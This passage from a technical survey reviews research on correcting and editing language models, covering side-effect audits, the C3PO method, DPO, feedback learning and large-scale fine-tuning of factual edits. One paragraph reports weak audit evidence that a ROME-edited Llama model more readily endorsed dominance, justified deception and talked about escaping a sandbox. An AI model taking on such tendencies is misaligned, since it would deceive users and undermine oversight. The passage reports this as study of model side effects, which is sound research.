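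With the weakest protection, editing changed the top token on about 70 percent of zsRE's locality questions, yet it raised the usual score. The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between methods. On zsRE, AlphaEdit had a better teacher-forced score than MEMIT (45.3 against 43.3 percent) but a worse KL divergence (0.92 against 0.59). Across ten methods, rankings by the usual locality scores were almost unrelated between CounterFact and zsRE, while rankings by divergence and overlap were fairly stable.

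A developer can't tell from a sensitive measure alone which changes matter. A measure based on the first token counts a switch from "The city of Vienna" to "Vienna" as a change, and it misses a reply that begins as before but ends differently. Some of the change on zsRE may be a harmless change of format, since the edits taught the model to give short answers. The share of replies that matched the dataset's exact wording rose from 0.2 percent before editing to about 5 percent at the weaker protection settings. The average divergence can also be small even when some individual answers reverse.

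Some later papers combine several measures. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports KL divergence and token overlap as well as the standard locality score. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) checks for side effects in other contexts where the same tokens are appropriate, in the full next-token distribution on random text, and on tests of general ability.

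### An audit that looks for unexpected changes

All these tests require the developer to decide in advance what to look for. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to read answers from the base and changed models and propose differences between them. A statistical test then checks each proposed difference.

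1. The auditor assembles groups of related prompts and has both models answer them under the same sampling settings. The paper uses three prompt sets. Persona asks whether the model would say a given statement, with 135 groups for traits such as agreeableness. BOLD contains the opening words of Wikipedia sentences to complete, in 50 groups. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, in 15 groups.
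2. Within each group, the auditor sets some prompts aside. A strong language model, GPT-5, reads about 20 answers from each model to the remaining prompts and writes a short description of how the two models differ.
3. A cheaper model then reads this description and one answer to a held-out prompt, without being told which model produced it. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the base model, and repeats this for a balanced sample of answers from both models.
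4. The auditor calculates how often a randomly chosen base-model answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen answer from the changed model. This figure, called the AUC, is 0.5 if the description is useless and 1 if it separates the models perfectly. A rank test gives a p-value, the probability of a separation at least this good if the description had no predictive value.
5. A correction for multiple tests decides which differences count as confirmed.

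The last step is necessary because 135 useless descriptions, each tested at the 5 percent level, would produce about seven false positives on average. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position i with a limit of 0.05 × i/135, which is 0.00037 for the smallest p-value and 0.0037 for the tenth. It finds the last p-value within its limit and confirms every difference up to that point. This keeps the expected share of confirmed differences that are false to about 5 percent.

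To test the method, Pope and colleagues compared a Gemini model with a copy that had a hidden instruction to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a Buddhist or a narcissist. They ran the audit four times for each of 36 personas, using only prompts about other traits. Every run produced at least one confirmed description that matched the persona. On average, 65 percent of the prompt groups produced such a description. This is a fairly easy test, because such an instruction probably changes behavior more visibly than a small weight edit.

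### Ten edits under the audit

Pope and colleagues then used ROME to make ten successive edits to Llama-3-8B's weights. One edit gave Tirana, the capital of Albania, as the city where Abel Seyler lived when he died. Others involved Tajikistan, two American universities and the year in which the Kh-58, a Soviet missile, entered service. The usual scores were good for efficacy and generalization (both 98.3 percent) and fair for locality (80.3 percent).

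The audit confirmed an average of 41 of the 135 proposed differences on Persona, 37 of 50 on BOLD and 13 of 15 on TruthfulQA. The clearest difference was that the edited model often turned to politics and human rights in Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, whatever the prompt was about. In one group of BOLD prompts about entertainers, it described many entertainers as exiles, prisoners or victims of assassination. The description of this difference had an AUC of 0.88 within that group, but only 0.56 on other groups.

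Pope and colleagues link the drift to the edited facts. Albania and Tajikistan appear in those facts, but Belarus doesn't. The study used a single set of ten edits, so it can't show whether ten facts about, say, Brazil would have produced a drift toward Brazil.

The edited model also tended to turn open questions into questionnaires with rating scales or diagnostic labels. The usual scoring of Persona misses this because it uses only the probability that the model begins its answer with "Yes" or "No". On that measure, the average change across the 135 traits was about 0.015. Two models can both agree with a statement about anxiety even if one goes on to talk about coping with distress and the other names a psychiatric scale.

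The paper reports a third change, a greater readiness to endorse dominance and justify deception, but the evidence for it is weaker. Examples about maximizing impact, escaping a sandbox and using deception for good ends had AUCs between 0.58 and 0.60, so the judge could barely tell the models apart. The sandbox description did no better than chance on other prompt groups. The themes also come from a language model's summary of the confirmed differences, and Pope and colleagues didn't test them separately.

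### Distillation and unlearning

One of the other two case studies covers a much broader change, comparing Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained on a large collection of reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The other covers a change meant to be narrow, comparing Llama-2-7B with a version fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. The table gives the average number of confirmed differences over three runs.

| Change | Ratings per proposed difference | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
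|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 120 | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten ROME edits | 200 | 41.0 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Harry Potter unlearning | 400 | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

The distilled model reasoned step by step and stayed on the subject, as expected from its training. It also rejected harmful requests more consistently and more often described itself as an AI without feelings or goals. Its rate of agreement with narcissistic statements barely changed, but a description of its answers distinguished them from the base model's with an AUC of 0.90. The base model gave blunt replies mixed with anecdotes and flattery, while the distilled model analyzed what the statement meant.

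The unlearned model showed no confirmed differences on Persona. On BOLD it more often left sentences unfinished or completed them with vague or wrong information about people and organizations. None of the confirmed descriptions mentioned Harry Potter, so the damage had spread beyond the target. The damage was mild, with no AUC above 0.644.

These counts are only a rough measure of how much each model changed. The audit of the ROME edits used more ratings than the audit of distillation, so it could detect smaller differences, which may partly explain its higher count on BOLD. The unlearning audit was the most sensitive and still produced the fewest differences, which makes its low count more convincing. Several confirmed descriptions may also refer to the same underlying change. The counts also depend on the judge. For the ROME edits, the average count per prompt set was 29 with the main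 judge, 17 with GPT-5-nano and 14 with a Gemini model, though with all three judges the count was highest for distillation and lowest for unlearning.

### Changes that the prompts do not elicit

An audit can find a change only if its prompts trigger that change. If Pope and colleagues had used only Persona, they would have found nothing wrong with the unlearned model. Their audit also used single-turn conversations and answers of at most 112 tokens, so it couldn't detect changes that appear only late in a long conversation.

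*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a missed change. It covers a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is female. Two automated methods compared this model's answers with the original model's on 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. Both methods found side effects such as shorter answers and occasional repetition, but they missed the assumption about gender because few of the prompts gave it any chance to appear and the model never stated it.

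Measures can miss rare behavior even when the prompts elicit it. Kempf and colleagues also examined a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The description that it gave harmful advice was correct whenever it applied, but it applied to only 3.4 percent of the held-out prompts. If 3.4 percent of a model's answers were perfectly distinguishable from the base model's and the rest were indistinguishable, the AUC would be 0.034 × 1 + 0.966 × 0.5, or about 0.52. The weakest differences Pope and colleagues confirmed in any case study had AUCs of about 0.57, so their test would miss this difference unless the harmful answers were concentrated in a few prompt groups.

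Developers with access to a model's full token probabilities can look for changes that don't appear in its written answers. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that the original and fine-tuned models give to every possible next token, and reports that small shifts can reveal what fine-tuning changed, even on unrelated text. But token-level evidence is harder to interpret. When Kempf and colleagues used KL divergence to find the tokens where two models' predictions differed most, the differences were mainly in formatting.

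## How can a written correction become training data that marks its own limits?

A few words are enough to limit the Python rule from the first section to specific Python coding questions, but fine-tuning needs prompts and answers. In 2024, Stephan and colleagues automated this conversion with a method called C3PO (Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization). Its main idea was to include examples of where the correction should stop applying. The work is an early statement of the problem, and the models it used are now old. GPT-4 wrote the prompts, and Mistral-7B-Instruct was the model being corrected.

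### From one sentence to three sets of prompts

C3PO builds its data in four steps.

1. GPT-4 lists categories slightly broader than the rule's topic. For the Python rule, they included "Data structures in various languages" and "Statistical computing in different environments". Each category has to leave room for questions that the rule doesn't cover.
2. For each category, GPT-4 writes in-scope prompts, such as "How can I implement backprop in Python?", and near-scope prompts, such as "What good C++ libraries are there for trees?". It then rereads the near-scope prompts and replaces any that fall within the scope by mistake.
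3. Unrelated prompts come from an existing collection, the Open Instruction Generalist dataset, and don't depend on the rule.
4. The base model answers every prompt without seeing the rule. For in-scope prompts only, it then receives the rule together with its own answer and writes a revised version.

Each in-scope prompt now has two answers, the original and a revision marked as better. Each near-scope or unrelated prompt has only the base model's original answer, which the changed model should keep giving. Stephan and colleagues generated 960 near-scope prompts per correction and took another 960 unrelated ones. They held back a fifth of the prompts for testing.

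The base model writes both answers in a pair, so the two should differ mainly in what the rule changes. If GPT-4 had written the better answer, training on the pair would have had the side effect of teaching Mistral to imitate GPT-4's style and knowledge.

### What near-scope prompts rule out

Many rules fit the in-scope examples, and unrelated prompts eliminate only the crudest. The table lists four rules a model could learn from the Python data and how the model would behave under each.

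| Learned rule | Queue class in Python | Haitian revolution | C++ libraries for trees | Python or Julia for NLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give only code | Code | Code | Code | Code |
| Give only code on programming topics | Code | As before | Code | Code |
| Give only code when the prompt mentions Python | Code | As before | As before | Code |
| Give only code for specific Python coding questions | Code | As before | As before | As before |

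The Haitian question eliminates the first rule, but a thousand more history questions would not eliminate any others. The C++ question eliminates the second rule, and the Julia question eliminates the third. Near-scope prompts therefore provide most of the information about where the boundary lies.

Near-scope prompts are also the most at risk, because their gradients probably resemble those of in-scope prompts. Tuning experiments by Stephan and colleagues fit this account. Training needed both near-scope and unrelated examples, but raising the weight on near-scope examples above 0.1 sharply reduced adherence to the correction while barely reducing overgeneralization. The weight on unrelated examples mattered little as long as it was above zero.

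Researchers have long used contrasting examples to reduce the amount of data a learner needs. *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (2025) analyzes learners that use information about how their contrasting examples were chosen. Gradient descent doesn't use that information. It treats the Julia question as one more example, which the model may simply memorize, so a developer needs many near-scope prompts rather than one for each wrong rule.

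### Direct preference optimization

C3PO trains on the in-scope pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The usual method at the time had two stages. Developers first trained a reward model r(x, y) to score answers, then trained the language model π to maximize

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where π₀ is the reference model, here the base model, and β is a positive number that sets the cost of moving away from it. For any given reward, the best model has a known form:

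π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β × ln Z(x)

The second ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which a judge prefers answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ with probability σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

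L_DPO = −ln σ( β × ln[ π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) ] − β × ln[ π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

A developer can minimize this directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model and without sampling new answers during training.

For the Queue prompt, y⁺ is a bare snippet and y⁻ is the same snippet with an explanation. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of y⁺ and halves that of y⁻. With β = 1, the loss falls to 0.223. With β = 0.1, the value in C3PO, it falls only to 0.626, and the gradient that widens the gap between the two ratios keeps most of its initial strength.

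Stephan and colleagues worked out where this pressure leads when the base model writes the rejected answers and the same model, prompted to revise, writes the preferred ones. If π⁺ is the distribution of revised answers, the optimum is proportional to

π₀(y|x) × ( π⁺(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )^(1/β)

With β = 1, the optimum is exactly π⁺, and a smaller β exaggerates the difference between the revised answers and the base model's. Suppose the base model gives bare code 10 percent of the time and the revised answers are bare code 70 percent of the time. The optimum gives bare code 70 percent of the time with β = 1, 98 percent with β = 0.5, and practically always with β = 0.1. A smaller β is useful when revisions follow the rule only partly, but it would also exaggerate any other regular difference between the two sets of answers, such as revised answers being shorter.

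### The terms that protect other behavior

DPO's penalty for moving away from the base model applies only to the prompts in its pairs, and in C3PO all of those are in scope. Nothing in the DPO loss protects the answer to the Julia question. The full loss therefore has two more terms:

L = L_DPO(in-scope pairs) + λ₁ × L_SFT(unrelated prompts) + λ₂ × L_SFT(near-scope prompts)

L_SFT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, computed here on the base model's own answers. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training protects existing behavior relative to applying the correction. The SFT terms have little effect at the start of training, because the model already produces such answers. Once the DPO term begins to shift answers outside the scope, the SFT terms pull the model back toward its original answers.

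A stricter version would match the base model's whole next-token distribution on these prompts instead of only raising the probability of one sampled answer. When Stephan and colleagues tried this, adherence on in-scope prompts fell substantially. They suggest that small changes outside the scope may be worth allowing. The cause of the drop is uncertain, because the two versions' losses would differ only by a constant if enough answers were sampled from the base model's unmodified distribution. The drop may come from using few samples, from sampling settings that favored likely tokens, or from how heavily each version was weighted in the total loss.

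Later work, by contrast, favors a KL term over sampled answers. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes control tokens that make a model refuse chosen categories of request. With Llama-3.1-8B, using more than one harmless example per harmful example barely reduced unnecessary refusals further, and the paper attributes most of the improvement to distribution matching on harmless requests. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) also uses a KL term in place of sampled answers. Its data have the same three parts as C3PO's: prompts with the true trigger for a behavior, with an incorrect trigger, and with no trigger.

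### How well C3PO worked

Stephan and colleagues tested 100 corrections. They wrote half of them, and GPT-4 wrote the other half. One correction was to use heart or kiss emojis in texts to a girlfriend named Maddie, and another was to use alliteration in brand names. For 14 of the corrections, they could check the answers with simple rules. For the rest, GPT-4 judged whether the new answer or the base model's followed the correction better, and they rescaled its ratings to run from −1 to 1. Adherence is the average score on in-scope prompts. Unwanted change is the average absolute score on near-scope and unrelated prompts. The overall score is the average of adherence and one minus the unwanted change.

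| Method | Adherence | Unwanted change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| Rule in the prompt, with reasoning first | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| Context distillation, in-scope prompts only | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.601 |
| Context distillation with protected prompts | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| DPO, in-scope pairs only | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.405 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.707 |

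According to the paper's abstract, overgeneralization fell by 30 percent, with adherence comparable to prompting. Based on the scores in the table, unwanted change was 0.35 points lower than with the plain prompt, a relative reduction of 70 percent, and adherence was 17 percent lower.

Putting the correction in the prompt led the model to overgeneralize, because it had to decide on every request whether the rule applied. One correction asked for a question-and-answer format in brochures for a healthcare clinic. When asked to discuss developing a health-insurance chatbot, a related task outside the rule's scope, the base model wrote a step-by-step development guide. With the rule in its prompt, it wrote something closer to a brochure for an invented product called HealthNav.

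Plain context distillation overgeneralized for a different reason. It fine-tuned the model only on the revised in-scope answers, so no training example showed where the new behavior should stop. Adding protected prompts halved the unwanted change but reduced adherence.

DPO without protection did worse than either, changing behavior more outside the scope than it improved adherence inside it. Adding the protective terms also helped the correction itself, raising adherence from 0.326 to 0.563. One plausible reason is that the DPO loss depends only on the gap between two answers. The loss can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability drops faster, and the lost probability then goes to text in neither answer. Training on the base model's ordinary answers would counter this.

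The unwanted-change score has two weaknesses. It takes absolute values and the models sampled their answers at random, so random differences between answers could raise the score even if the model had not changed. It also measures only the trait that the correction addresses, so it would not have shown if the Python correction had made history answers less accurate.

Stephan and colleagues also combined corrections by training a separate low-rank adapter for each and adding the adapters together. Across ten pairs of corrections, adherence and unwanted change were almost the same as with single corrections. They combined only two corrections at a time, so it is unclear what would happen with dozens.

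### Learning from feedback since 2024

Later research has mostly used written feedback to improve a model in general, with less attention to where a given piece of feedback stops applying. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, trained what they call a feedback-conditional policy. The model answers a question, a critic (GPT-5-nano in their experiments) comments on the answer, and training raises the probability of that answer given both the question and the comment. With enough data, the model learns

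π(answer | question, comment) ∝ π₀(answer | question) × p(comment | question, answer)

Suppose a base model gives bare code 10 percent of the time, and a reviewer writes "concise, no extra text" about 90 percent of bare-code answers and 5 percent of other answers. Putting that comment before the question raises the share of bare code to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.045), or 67 percent. A user can request good answers by putting a favorable comment there. In a second stage, the model answers questions preceded by favorable comments, receives new criticism, and trains on the result.

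This raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B on five mathematics benchmarks from 27.0 to 38.7 percent, about the same as a standard reinforcement learning method that used numerical scores from the same critic. The comments strongly affected accuracy, which on one benchmark was 68.5 percent after a favorable comment and 17.1 percent after a damning one. During the second stage, favorable comments that praised concise answers had a side effect. Answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable, so Luo and colleagues filtered out comments about length.

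They tested transfer to general instruction following, where the score rose slightly, but did not test near-scope behavior. Their method also leaves scope to the user, who chooses which comment to put before each question. It teaches a model to respond to comments rather than to apply one particular correction without a prompt.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) removes the feedback from the prompt. The method takes a user's next message, such as a complaint about format, and compares the probability of each token in the model's earlier answer with and without that message in the context. Training lowers the probability of tokens that the message makes less likely. After training on about 14,000 real conversations, Qwen3-8B improved on every benchmark in the main comparison. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved on instruction following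 but lost 1.2 points on hard mathematics and coding prompts.

Kleine Buening and colleagues check for side effects using general benchmarks and tests of whether a model keeps earlier preferences while learning new ones. They also show that a follow-up unrelated to the answer, such as a request to multiply 27 by 4 after an email draft, produces almost no learning signal. A near-scope test would instead use relevant feedback and a later prompt to which the feedback shouldn't apply. In one of their examples, a user asks for a more formal version of an email to a teammate. They expect the model to write work emails more formally afterwards, but their main experiments don't check whether emails to friends stay informal.

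Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, limit changes within an answer instead. When a critique followed the steps of the model's own solution, training changed only the tokens where the reasoning failed. With a complete reference solution, training pushed the model to change every token, even in correct steps, because the reference differed in wording and approach. A step-by-step critique therefore protects the correct parts of a faulty answer, but the model's answers to other prompts can still change.

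*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a September 2026 survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, lists four challenges common to the field: the quality of feedback models, the design of tools, adversarial feedback and the lack of formal guarantees. It does not list the scope of a correction, although it warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow them indiscriminately.

Research on assistants that store user preferences in memory has included tests of scope. *PersEvalBench* (2026) includes a user who only attends concerts by original artists, and an assistant that wrongly cites this rule when recommending a restaurant. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) counts an error only when a preference controls part of a decision outside its valid scope, so the assistant may still mention the preference. Similar cases would make good near-scope tests for corrections trained into the weights.

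### Dependence on the generating model's reading

In the notation of the first section, a correction needs a scope S and a desired output g. In C3PO, GPT-4 sets S by sorting prompts into in-scope and near-scope, and the base model sets g by revising its own answers. If GPT-4 counts requests to explain an error message as "specific Python coding questions", the corrected model will learn to answer them with only code, and doing so will lower the loss.

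The instructions to GPT-4 also steer it away from hard cases. In-scope prompts must be so clearly within the topic that every answer would need editing, and near-scope prompts so clearly outside it that none would. A question about why a Python function runs slowly may fit neither description, so the data can leave a gap where the rule is unclear, and the model's behavior there will depend on the base model's existing tendencies. The test prompts come from the same process and have the same gap. A good score shows that the model learned GPT-4's boundary on fairly clear cases, but the developer may have had a different boundary in mind.

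Different models can interpret the same rule differently. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) examine Constitutional AI, a method in which a model critiques and revises answers according to written principles. They point out that the method has no explicit step for checking whether a principle applies to a case, and that a model may take "harm" to mean only physical injury in one case and include reputational damage in another. Borrowing from law, they tried rewriting ambiguous rules and telling the models which interpretive approach to use. Each remedy made a panel of models agree more often on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real conversations. Agreement makes the training data more consistent, but the models could still agree on an interpretation that the developer would reject.

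The generating model may also fail to treat the correction as valid. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) reports experiments in which GPT-5 mini wrote feedback for training another model. On one set of mathematics tasks, the reference answers used base-9 arithmetic, and GPT-5 mini had trouble treating that convention as valid. Its reasoning became much longer, preliminary runs gained little accuracy, and the researchers dropped that condition. Before training, a developer therefore most needs to read the examples for corrections that contradict what the generating model treats as true, along with the borderline prompts that GPT-4's instructions leave out.

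## How well does fine-tuning carry out a correction?

Researchers who edit facts in language models long regarded supervised fine-tuning as a weak method. In the GPT-J test from the first section, fine-tuning changed nearly every target fact but preserved only 1 percent of unrelated predictions. The usual explanations were overfitting, in which a model learns the exact wording of its training examples, and catastrophic forgetting, in which it loses earlier abilities as it learns something new. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that editing studies ran fine-tuning badly.

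### Training on corrections in turn or all together

Editing tests usually present facts one at a time, and editing code trained on them the same way. It took gradient steps on the first correction until the model had learned it, then moved on to the second and never returned to the first. Yang and colleagues call this depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, taking one step on each correction or small batch of corrections before going through the whole list again.

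The order matters even in the two-weight model from the first section. Suppose the weights start at (1, 1), one correction requires an output of 4 on the input (1, 1), and another requires an output of 1 on (1, 0). Training the first to completion gives (2, 2). Training the second then lowers the first weight, giving (1, 2), so the output on (1, 1) falls to 3. Depth-first training stops there. A second pass through both corrections gives (1, 2.5), and further passes approach (1, 3), which satisfies both.

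Yang and colleagues compared depth-first and breadth-first training on real models, both with a batch size of 1. They let the edited models write their own answers instead of using teacher forcing. The table gives percentages for zsRE, with depth-first training before the arrow and breadth-first after it. General ability is the average score on five capability benchmarks, including MMLU and the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K. FT-M is the fine-tuning method from the third section, and AdaLoRA is a low-rank adapter.

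| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalization | General ability | General ability, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, FT-M | 75.3 → 99.7 | 67.2 → 91.8 | 28.3 → 39.3 | 57.3 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, AdaLoRA | 3.8 → 90.5 | 3.3 → 69.7 | 44.8 → 49.9 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FT-M | 58.7 → 99.8 | 34.6 → 77.6 | 25.4 → 34.3 | 58.5 |
| Mistral-7B, FT-M | 41.1 → 100.0 | 24.6 → 83.5 | 18.1 → 15.6 | 44.8 |

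To find out where the depth-first failures came from, they split 1,000 corrections into five equal groups. After depth-first training on all five, LLaMA-3-8B gave the new answer for 96 percent of the last group but only 51 percent of the first, because later corrections had overwritten earlier ones. After five breadth-first passes, it gave the new answer for 97 to 99 percent of each group.

Changing the order did not help every version of fine-tuning. Two other methods stayed near zero on most tests, one because it trains only on the last token of each answer and the other because it restricts the trainable weights too tightly. Changing the order also did not reliably protect other abilities. General ability fell for FT-M on Mistral, and it fell from 49.9 to 39.3 percent for AdaLoRA on LLaMA-3-8B with CounterFact.

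### Batch size and the choice of layer

Much of the remaining damage came from computing each update from a single correction. The gradient for one correction reflects that example's peculiarities, and consecutive updates can move the weights in very different directions. Averaging the gradients of a batch cancels some of this variation. When Yang and colleagues kept breadth-first training and increased the batch size, general ability under FT-M rose substantially and exceeded that under AdaLoRA. Larger batches reduced generalization somewhat, more for AdaLoRA than for FT-M.

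They then tested which weights to train. Each layer of these models has an attention component and a feed-forward component (the MLP). The MLP's last matrix, the down-projection, turns its intermediate results back into the layer's output. For LLaMA-3-8B, they tried five choices of weights in each of 32 layers, or 160 fine-tuning runs with 1,000 corrections each. Almost every choice gave near-perfect efficacy, so they couldn't use efficacy to decide where to train.

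The other two criteria conflicted. Training a whole layer or a whole MLP led to better generalization, especially in early layers, while training a single MLP matrix in a later layer did less harm to general ability. Yang and colleagues prioritized general ability, reasoning that a developer can improve generalization by adding differently worded examples. They chose the down-projection in layer 22 for LLaMA and in layer 6 for Qwen, and all of layer 23 for Mistral. Training the down-projection in a later layer was a good default, though not always the best choice.

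Training all the weights gave higher generalization but sometimes severely reduced general ability. After 3,000 zsRE corrections, general ability fell from 57.3 to 40.4 percent for LLaMA and from 44.8 to 16.1 percent for Mistral. Yang and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning is too destructive for practical editing, but their Qwen results don't fit this conclusion well. Qwen scored 59.1 percent after the same training, up from 58.5, and its lowest score on any of the three datasets was 53.5 percent.

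### Results with up to 100,000 corrections

The resulting method, LocFT-BF, combines breadth-first order, mini-batches and a single chosen location. Yang and colleagues compared it with six specialized editing methods on 3,000 corrections from each of three datasets. The table gives some results for LLaMA-3-8B on zsRE.

| Method | Efficacy (%) | Generalization (%) | General ability (%) | Seconds per correction |
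|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 57.0 | 0.27 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 | 59.4 | 57.4 | 0.58 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 54.7 | 12.31 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9 | 22.7 | 55.9 | 0.22 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 25.7 | 9.90 |

LocFT-BF had the highest efficacy for all nine combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 33.7 percentage points over the next best method. One dataset, WikiBigEdit, contains real facts from Wikipedia. The researchers removed every question that any of the three models already answered correctly, so the remaining edits were genuine corrections. On these, LLaMA-3-8B reached 98.9 percent efficacy and 73.8 percent generalization. For every method, the researchers also added a stop marker to each training answer to address the run-on answers described in the third section.

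With 100,000 zsRE corrections, LocFT-BF kept efficacy near 100 percent on both LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and preserved general ability, while the two strongest competitors lost general ability sharply after about 20,000 corrections. In the largest test, Yang and colleagues gave the same 100,000 corrections to a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. Efficacy was 99.8 percent, and general ability fell only from 64.8 to 62.5 percent. Generalization was 57.6 percent, which means that for more than 40 percent of the corrections, the model learned the answer to the trained question but answered the paraphrase incorrectly.

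Breadth-first training needs all the corrections at once. When a new one arrives, the developer has to add it to the stored collection and train again, or wait until there are enough for a batch. Training takes only a fraction of a second per correction. However, LocFT-BF can revisit earlier corrections, which gives it an advantage over methods that process a stream without going back, so the comparison partly reflects this difference in how the methods use the data.

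The more serious limitation is that Yang and colleagues measured general ability instead of locality. They consider benchmarks a more rigorous test of whether editing disturbs unrelated knowledge, but MMLU and GSM8K contain few questions close to any given correction. If an edit meant to move Selma Kurz to London also moved Leibniz there, the model's scores on both benchmarks would stay the same. The results are therefore strong evidence on efficacy and broad ability, but they don't establish how much near-scope behavior changed.

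### Fine-tuning and direct edits on a masked diffusion model

Park and Jo (2026) obtained a less favorable result for fine-tuning in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and repeatedly fills in the positions where its predictions are most confident, rather than writing from left to right, until no blanks remain. Park and Jo edited LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with eight billion weights, using MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning, which restricts the update to reduce interference.

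MEMIT searches for an internal value that makes the model predict the new answer, then changes the weights to produce that value. When MEMIT is applied to LLaDA unchanged, the search assumes that the whole answer is still blank. But LLaDA also passes through partly filled states when it generates an answer of several tokens, so Park and Jo added those states to the search. The table compares both versions with fine-tuning. Specificity is how often the model still gives the original answer for a neighboring subject.

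| Dataset | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, 500 facts | Constrained fine-tuning | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| CounterFact, 500 facts | MEMIT | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| CounterFact, 500 facts | MEMIT with partly filled states | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| KAMEL, 200 two-token answers | Constrained fine-tuning | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| KAMEL, 200 two-token answers | MEMIT | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
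| KAMEL, 200 two-token answers | MEMIT with partly filled states | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.12 |

On CounterFact, fine-tuning installed the new answer more reliably than MEMIT did, but carried it over to paraphrases less than half as often as the improved version. The methods preserved the model's other knowledge and abilities about equally well. After fine-tuning, the average on six capability benchmarks was 76.2, against 76.3 for the unedited model. Specificity on CounterFact was low even before editing, with the unedited LLaDA scoring only about 0.18, because it often didn't know the neighboring facts. Fine-tuning did slightly better than MEMIT on specificity.

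Several differences could explain why the two studies reach opposite verdicts, and the type of model is only one of them. The wording of the training examples is probably more important. In the CounterFact test that Yang and colleagues used, each generalization prompt has irrelevant text in front of the question. MEMIT prepares for this by optimizing each edit with several random prefixes, while their fine-tuning used only the bare question. Their own CounterFact results then resemble those on LLaDA:

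| Method (generalization on CounterFact, %) | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 48.5 | 28.2 | 40.9 |
| LocFT-BF, bare question only | 33.2 | 39.5 | 11.8 |
| LocFT-BF with five prefixed copies | 50.9 | 49.7 | 44.9 |

Without the prefixed copies, fine-tuning generalized worse than MEMIT on two of the three models. Adding the copies made it generalize better than MEMIT on all three, and it lost almost no efficacy or general ability.

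The studies also optimized fine-tuning differently. Park and Jo searched for the best constraint strength, while Yang and colleagues varied the training order, batch size and location of the weight updates. The number of corrections also matters. MEMIT reduced LLaMA's general ability from 57.3 to 19.3 percent over 3,000 CounterFact corrections, but Park and Jo found no such decline when they applied up to 2,000 to LLaDA in one batch. Comparing direct edits with breadth-first fine-tuning on varied wording would be a fairer test of whether direct edits generalize better on LLaDA.

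### Who writes the training answers

In all these experiments, the training answers come from a fixed dataset. Researchers call this off-policy training because the answers don't come from the current model (the "policy"). In on-policy training, the model learns from its own answers to the prompts. Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy. A reward function scores the model's answers, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

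In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the side effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. One set of models learned by supervised fine-tuning, using worked answers from the larger models DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o for mathematics and chemistry. The other set learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and no penalty for moving away from the base model. They measured forgetting in the language models on six unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, coding and instruction following, and in the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

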